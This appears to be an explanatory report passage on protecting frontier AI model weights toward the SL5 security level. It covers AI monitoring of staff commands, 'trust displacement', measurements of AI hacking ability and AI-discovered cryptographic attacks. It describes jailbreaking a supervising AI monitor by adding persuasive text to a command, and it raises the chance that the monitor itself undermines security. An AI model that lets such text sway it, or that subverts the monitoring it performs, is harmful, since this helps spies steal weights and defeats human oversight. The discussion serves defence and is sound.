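Some developers have asked for stronger laws. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks and publish the results. A government agency would have the authority to act on the findings. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei went further in November with proposals that include audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

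A company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone, because the rule would slow its competitors too. But large companies may also favour rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot, and a general call for regulation commits them to very little. Their position on a specific requirement, such as a deadline for every developer to pass an independent test at SL4, would be better evidence of what they want.

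Audits could also settle the dispute over the December ratings. If RAND's assessors lacked access to Anthropic's internal systems, Anthropic could grant it to them or to another qualified team, and let the team publish a level without revealing how the defences work. Neuberger told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A law could require such an audit of every frontier developer, including those that would not volunteer for one.

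## What must be built early, and what can AI help with later?

A company aiming for SL5 cannot do all the work at once, and some of it may be much easier in a few years if AI can do it. Brundage's case for starting early depends on physical work being slower than software work. If AI makes the software work quick enough, a company could leave much of it until later, although attackers will have better AI by then too.

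### Supervising every command

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, argues in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* that stolen weights matter most once AI is very powerful, and that people who worry about theft overlook that companies will by then have powerful AI to help prevent it. He is mainly interested in precautions that would take too much labour for people to carry out. He concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers first have to take over an insider's account.

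He first proposes having an AI read every command an employee types before the computer runs it. The AI would block very suspicious commands and alert a colleague, and mark mildly suspicious ones for later review. Suppose 1,000 employees each type 200 commands a day. Reading them all, at ten seconds each, would take about 70 people working full-time. If an AI read them and passed on one in a thousand, people would have only 200 a day to check. Human monitors would also see a lot of sensitive material, which would make them good targets for a spy agency.

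Shlegeris calls his second proposal "trust displacement". An administrator would describe a task in plain English and an AI would write and run the commands, so the administrator would no longer need the power to run them. A spy may be able to write a harmful command that looks innocent, but would find it harder to write an English request that tricks the AI into producing one. Suppose this reduced the number of people with dangerous access from 50 to five, and each had a 1 per cent chance of working for a spy agency. The chance that at least one of them did would fall from about 40 per cent to about 5 per cent.

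AI could also set much finer permissions. SELinux, a set of security tools for the Linux operating system, can restrict each program to the access it needs. Many Linux systems come with standard SELinux rules, but organisations rarely write detailed ones of their own because writing and correcting them is tedious. An AI could write a hundred lines of rules for one small program, run the program, see what the rules wrongly blocked, and revise them. Finally, AI could investigate every security alert, including the many that people have no time to look into.

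Shlegeris does not claim that these measures would make SL5 easy, and he is very unsure how much they would reduce the overall risk. He assumes that the supervising AI is not trying to undermine security. A company that doubted this would need other measures, such as sting operations to test the AI.

Jailbreaks are a more immediate problem, because a spy could add text to a command to persuade the AI to let the command through. In some investigations, the company could avoid this by not showing the AI any text the suspect wrote. A spy also has few chances to practise. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and each failure had a 50 per cent chance of exposing the spy, one who kept trying would have only about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding before being caught.

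But the spy's government could practise on public models, and if it stole the supervising model, it could practise on an exact copy. So the company would have to guard that model's weights too.

### What AI does for attackers

Researchers measure a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, models could complete tasks about 34 times longer after the two years it might take to build a secure data centre. Two later models exceeded this trend, but the estimate is uncertain because only six of the test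 tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

The AI Security Institute's hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and secure and has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

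RAND's weakest class of attacker is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, which would pay for five typical runs. But the test does not show that an amateur could break into an AI company. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result suggests that an attacker's budget is becoming a less reliable guide to their abilities. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weights, had warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that AI was likely to strengthen attackers with few resources, and proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

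Models can also find unknown flaws in real products. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges, most of which used current software and hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system and a modern mobile device, among other products. But it solved none of the hardest challenges and could not break into fully hardened targets. On separate tests of avoiding detection, Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and Sol 51 per cent. These models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, which supports Shlegeris's emphasis on monitoring.

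AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness, according to Paganini (2026) in *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker solves it in blocks, and the work grows exponentially with block size. The new attack roughly halves the necessary block size, which reduces an attack of 2^128 steps to about 2^64. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic announced it.

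In November 2026, Anthropic published another attack found by a Claude model, a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack did not break current American standards but expected it to improve. Neither attack lets anyone steal weights today, but the SL5 design uses signatures to decide which code may run and encryption to protect the links between sites. HAWK's designers could withdraw it immediately because nobody was relying on it. Replacing a scheme built into thousands of chips would be much harder, so companies should ask chip makers now for a way to change the scheme later.

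### How long defenders have

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter in August 2026, after models under test broke into outside companies' systems (Crellin (2026), *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that defenders have "a limited window" before AI-assisted attacks become far more common and sophisticated. It asks organisations to fix their worst weaknesses immediately, and governments and AI companies to give more defenders access to capable models.

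Some signatories sell the tools the letter recommends, so they have a commercial reason to sound urgent. But government agencies with nothing to sell have given much the same warning. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would help defenders over time but was also making attacks faster and more sophisticated. They expected the change within months.

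The window lasts roughly until attackers can use models as good as the defenders'. The AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking. If that lag continues, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. Criminals already use weaker models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the increase began in September, but that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses.

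Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026) reports his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking AI can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or fails, but a defender often gets no such signal. Defenders also have to work on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

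This argument applies more to a hospital than to an AI company guarding its weights. The company gets the best models first, and a weight enclave runs very little software. If an AI wrongly blocks an employee's command, few people are affected and a colleague can quickly correct the mistake. Searching the company's own software for flaws also gives the AI the same clear signal that attackers get. AI should therefore help frontier developers more than it helps most other defenders, at least against criminals and individual insiders. It will help less against a state that has its own strong models, secret knowledge of software flaws and access to the company's suppliers.

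### The parts that stay slow

A company can divide its security work according to what makes each part slow.

| Part of the programme | What takes the time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that protect their own memory | Makers must include the protection before they send a finished design to the factory | Help to design and check the chip, but not manufacture it |
| Secure buildings | Finding a site, construction, shielding and inspection | Very little |
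| Staff vetting | Interviews, repeated checks and perhaps new laws | Search records and notice inconsistencies |
| Suppliers | Investigating firms, negotiating contracts and inspecting parts | Review suppliers' code and documents |
| Code review | The reviewers' attention | Most of the reading |
| Monitoring and permissions | Investigating alerts and writing detailed rules | Most of the routine work |
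| Formal proofs that a system behaves as designed | Scarce specialists | Most of the proof, though people must check that it proves the right thing |

Chips are the clearest case for starting early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features take years to develop, and that a company cannot influence a chip maker's plans once they are set. A company that misses the chance to influence one design has to wait for the next, however good its AI is by then.

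Formal proofs are the best candidate for work that can wait until AI can help. A simple checking program can verify a proof line by line, so a company can use one without trusting the AI that wrote it. But the proof covers only what people thought to state. A chip may pass every check and still reveal secrets through its power use if nobody included power use in the description.

### Six months to switch on SL5

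The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would need to have the buildings, chips, vetted staff and approved suppliers before it made that decision. It could presumably use the six months to move its model into the enclaves, disconnect the network and introduce the stricter rules. Until it decided, it would avoid most of the disruption to research. The dates fit RAND's 2024 estimate that the missing measures might take around five years.

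Developers expect to automate their own research at about the same time or sooner. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and quote Amodei as saying that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor. That would be between early 2027 and early 2028, counting from the draft's publication in March 2026. By November 2026, Anthropic had declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research, at which it recommends roughly SL4 security.

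The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* forecasts that SL5 will probably arrive after automated research unless companies change course. Suppose a company has automated researchers at the start of 2028. If the option to adopt SL5 already exists and the company uses it immediately, SL5 arrives six months late. If the option is not ready until the end of 2029, SL5 arrives two and a half years late.

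During that gap, the company would have a model worth stealing but lack the buildings or chips to protect it fully. It could restrict access to a few people, keep the model out of public products and use Shlegeris's methods. These methods matter most if the slow work is late, so the company would need to have tried them beforehand.

### What specialists would do first

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, is a broad attempt to rank the work that remains. The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. They then calculated

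cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit equally among the existing efforts and one new effort. The published lists below merge a few similar projects.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national policy to deter theft and sabotage | A library of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
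| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI might attack its own host |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports |
| 7 | Ways to audit AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | A sealed module for weights | Linking AI abilities to their effects on society |
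| 9 | Formal proofs of security | Agreed terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government help with background checks |

The exact order of the projects means little. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted them from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 people rated a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by more than six points. Fewer than 12 points separate first place from ninth, so two such changes could close the gap.

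The two lists differ so much because the most important projects tend to be hard, and many people may already be working on them. Confidential computing scored 42.7 for importance but 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The library scored 8.8 for importance, the lowest of the 20 leading projects, and 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, the highest. Auditing had the second-highest score for cost-effectiveness, but the published cost-effectiveness list omits it because it was already among the most important projects.

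Three authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and two of them are co-founders who hold shares. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and it could profit from the recommendations on red-teaming, audits, standards and public-private investment. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for supervising AI agents. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias. Their review is a useful check, but it cannot remove any influence Irregular had on which questions the experts answered.

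### An order of work

Neither list shows when a project has to begin. The cost-effectiveness formula tends to favour the wrong order because it gives difficult projects lower scores, and those often need an early start. A company should therefore calculate the latest start date for each project by subtracting the time it takes from the date it is needed, and begin with the project that has the earliest start date.

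By that rule, the company should first give chip makers its requirements and begin preparing sites. Work on confidential computing and the sealed module should also start early, despite their low scores for cost-effectiveness. The experts disagreed less about the importance of confidential computing than about that of any other leading project. The first steps are fairly cheap, since a company can specify a chip or reserve a site before paying for thousands of chips or a finished building. The company should also begin vetting staff and investigating suppliers, and ask the government for any help it needs. Deterrence and intelligence sharing depend on governments, so a company can only press for them.

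Alongside this slow work, the company should take cheap steps that reduce risk immediately. It can let fewer people use the weights, rehearse its response to a theft and commission an independent audit. Irregular has a commercial interest, so its advice on audits should be treated with care. But the dispute over Anthropic's security rating in December 2026 is a separate reason to want audits, and an audit would also show the company which weaknesses to fix first.

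Next, the company should test AI monitoring and finer permissions on the models it already has. Shlegeris asks whether current models would be good enough for his methods if companies never had models they trusted more. A company could find out by having an AI monitor staff commands without blocking them while a red team imitates a spy. If the AI catches most of the red team's attempts and raises few false alarms, the company can let it block commands.

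Most formal proofs and large software rewrites can wait for better AI. The experts' effort scores for this work may soon be out of date, because they reflect how hard it was at the time of scoring. The company should still keep its critical systems small and simple from the start, since even a very capable AI will find it hard to prove that a sprawling system is secure.

The restrictions that slow research most should come last, when a model is dangerous enough to need them. If research is automated in 2027, the new chips and buildings will come too late to protect the first models that automate it. The company will then have to delay those models or depend on the cheap measures and AI monitoring. The new chips and buildings would still protect later models.

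Starting the slow work now need not take many people away from alignment, because it mainly requires builders, chip designers, investigators and money. AI monitoring needs some alignment researchers, but Shlegeris points out that a company can use the same monitoring methods to supervise AI systems it does not trust.
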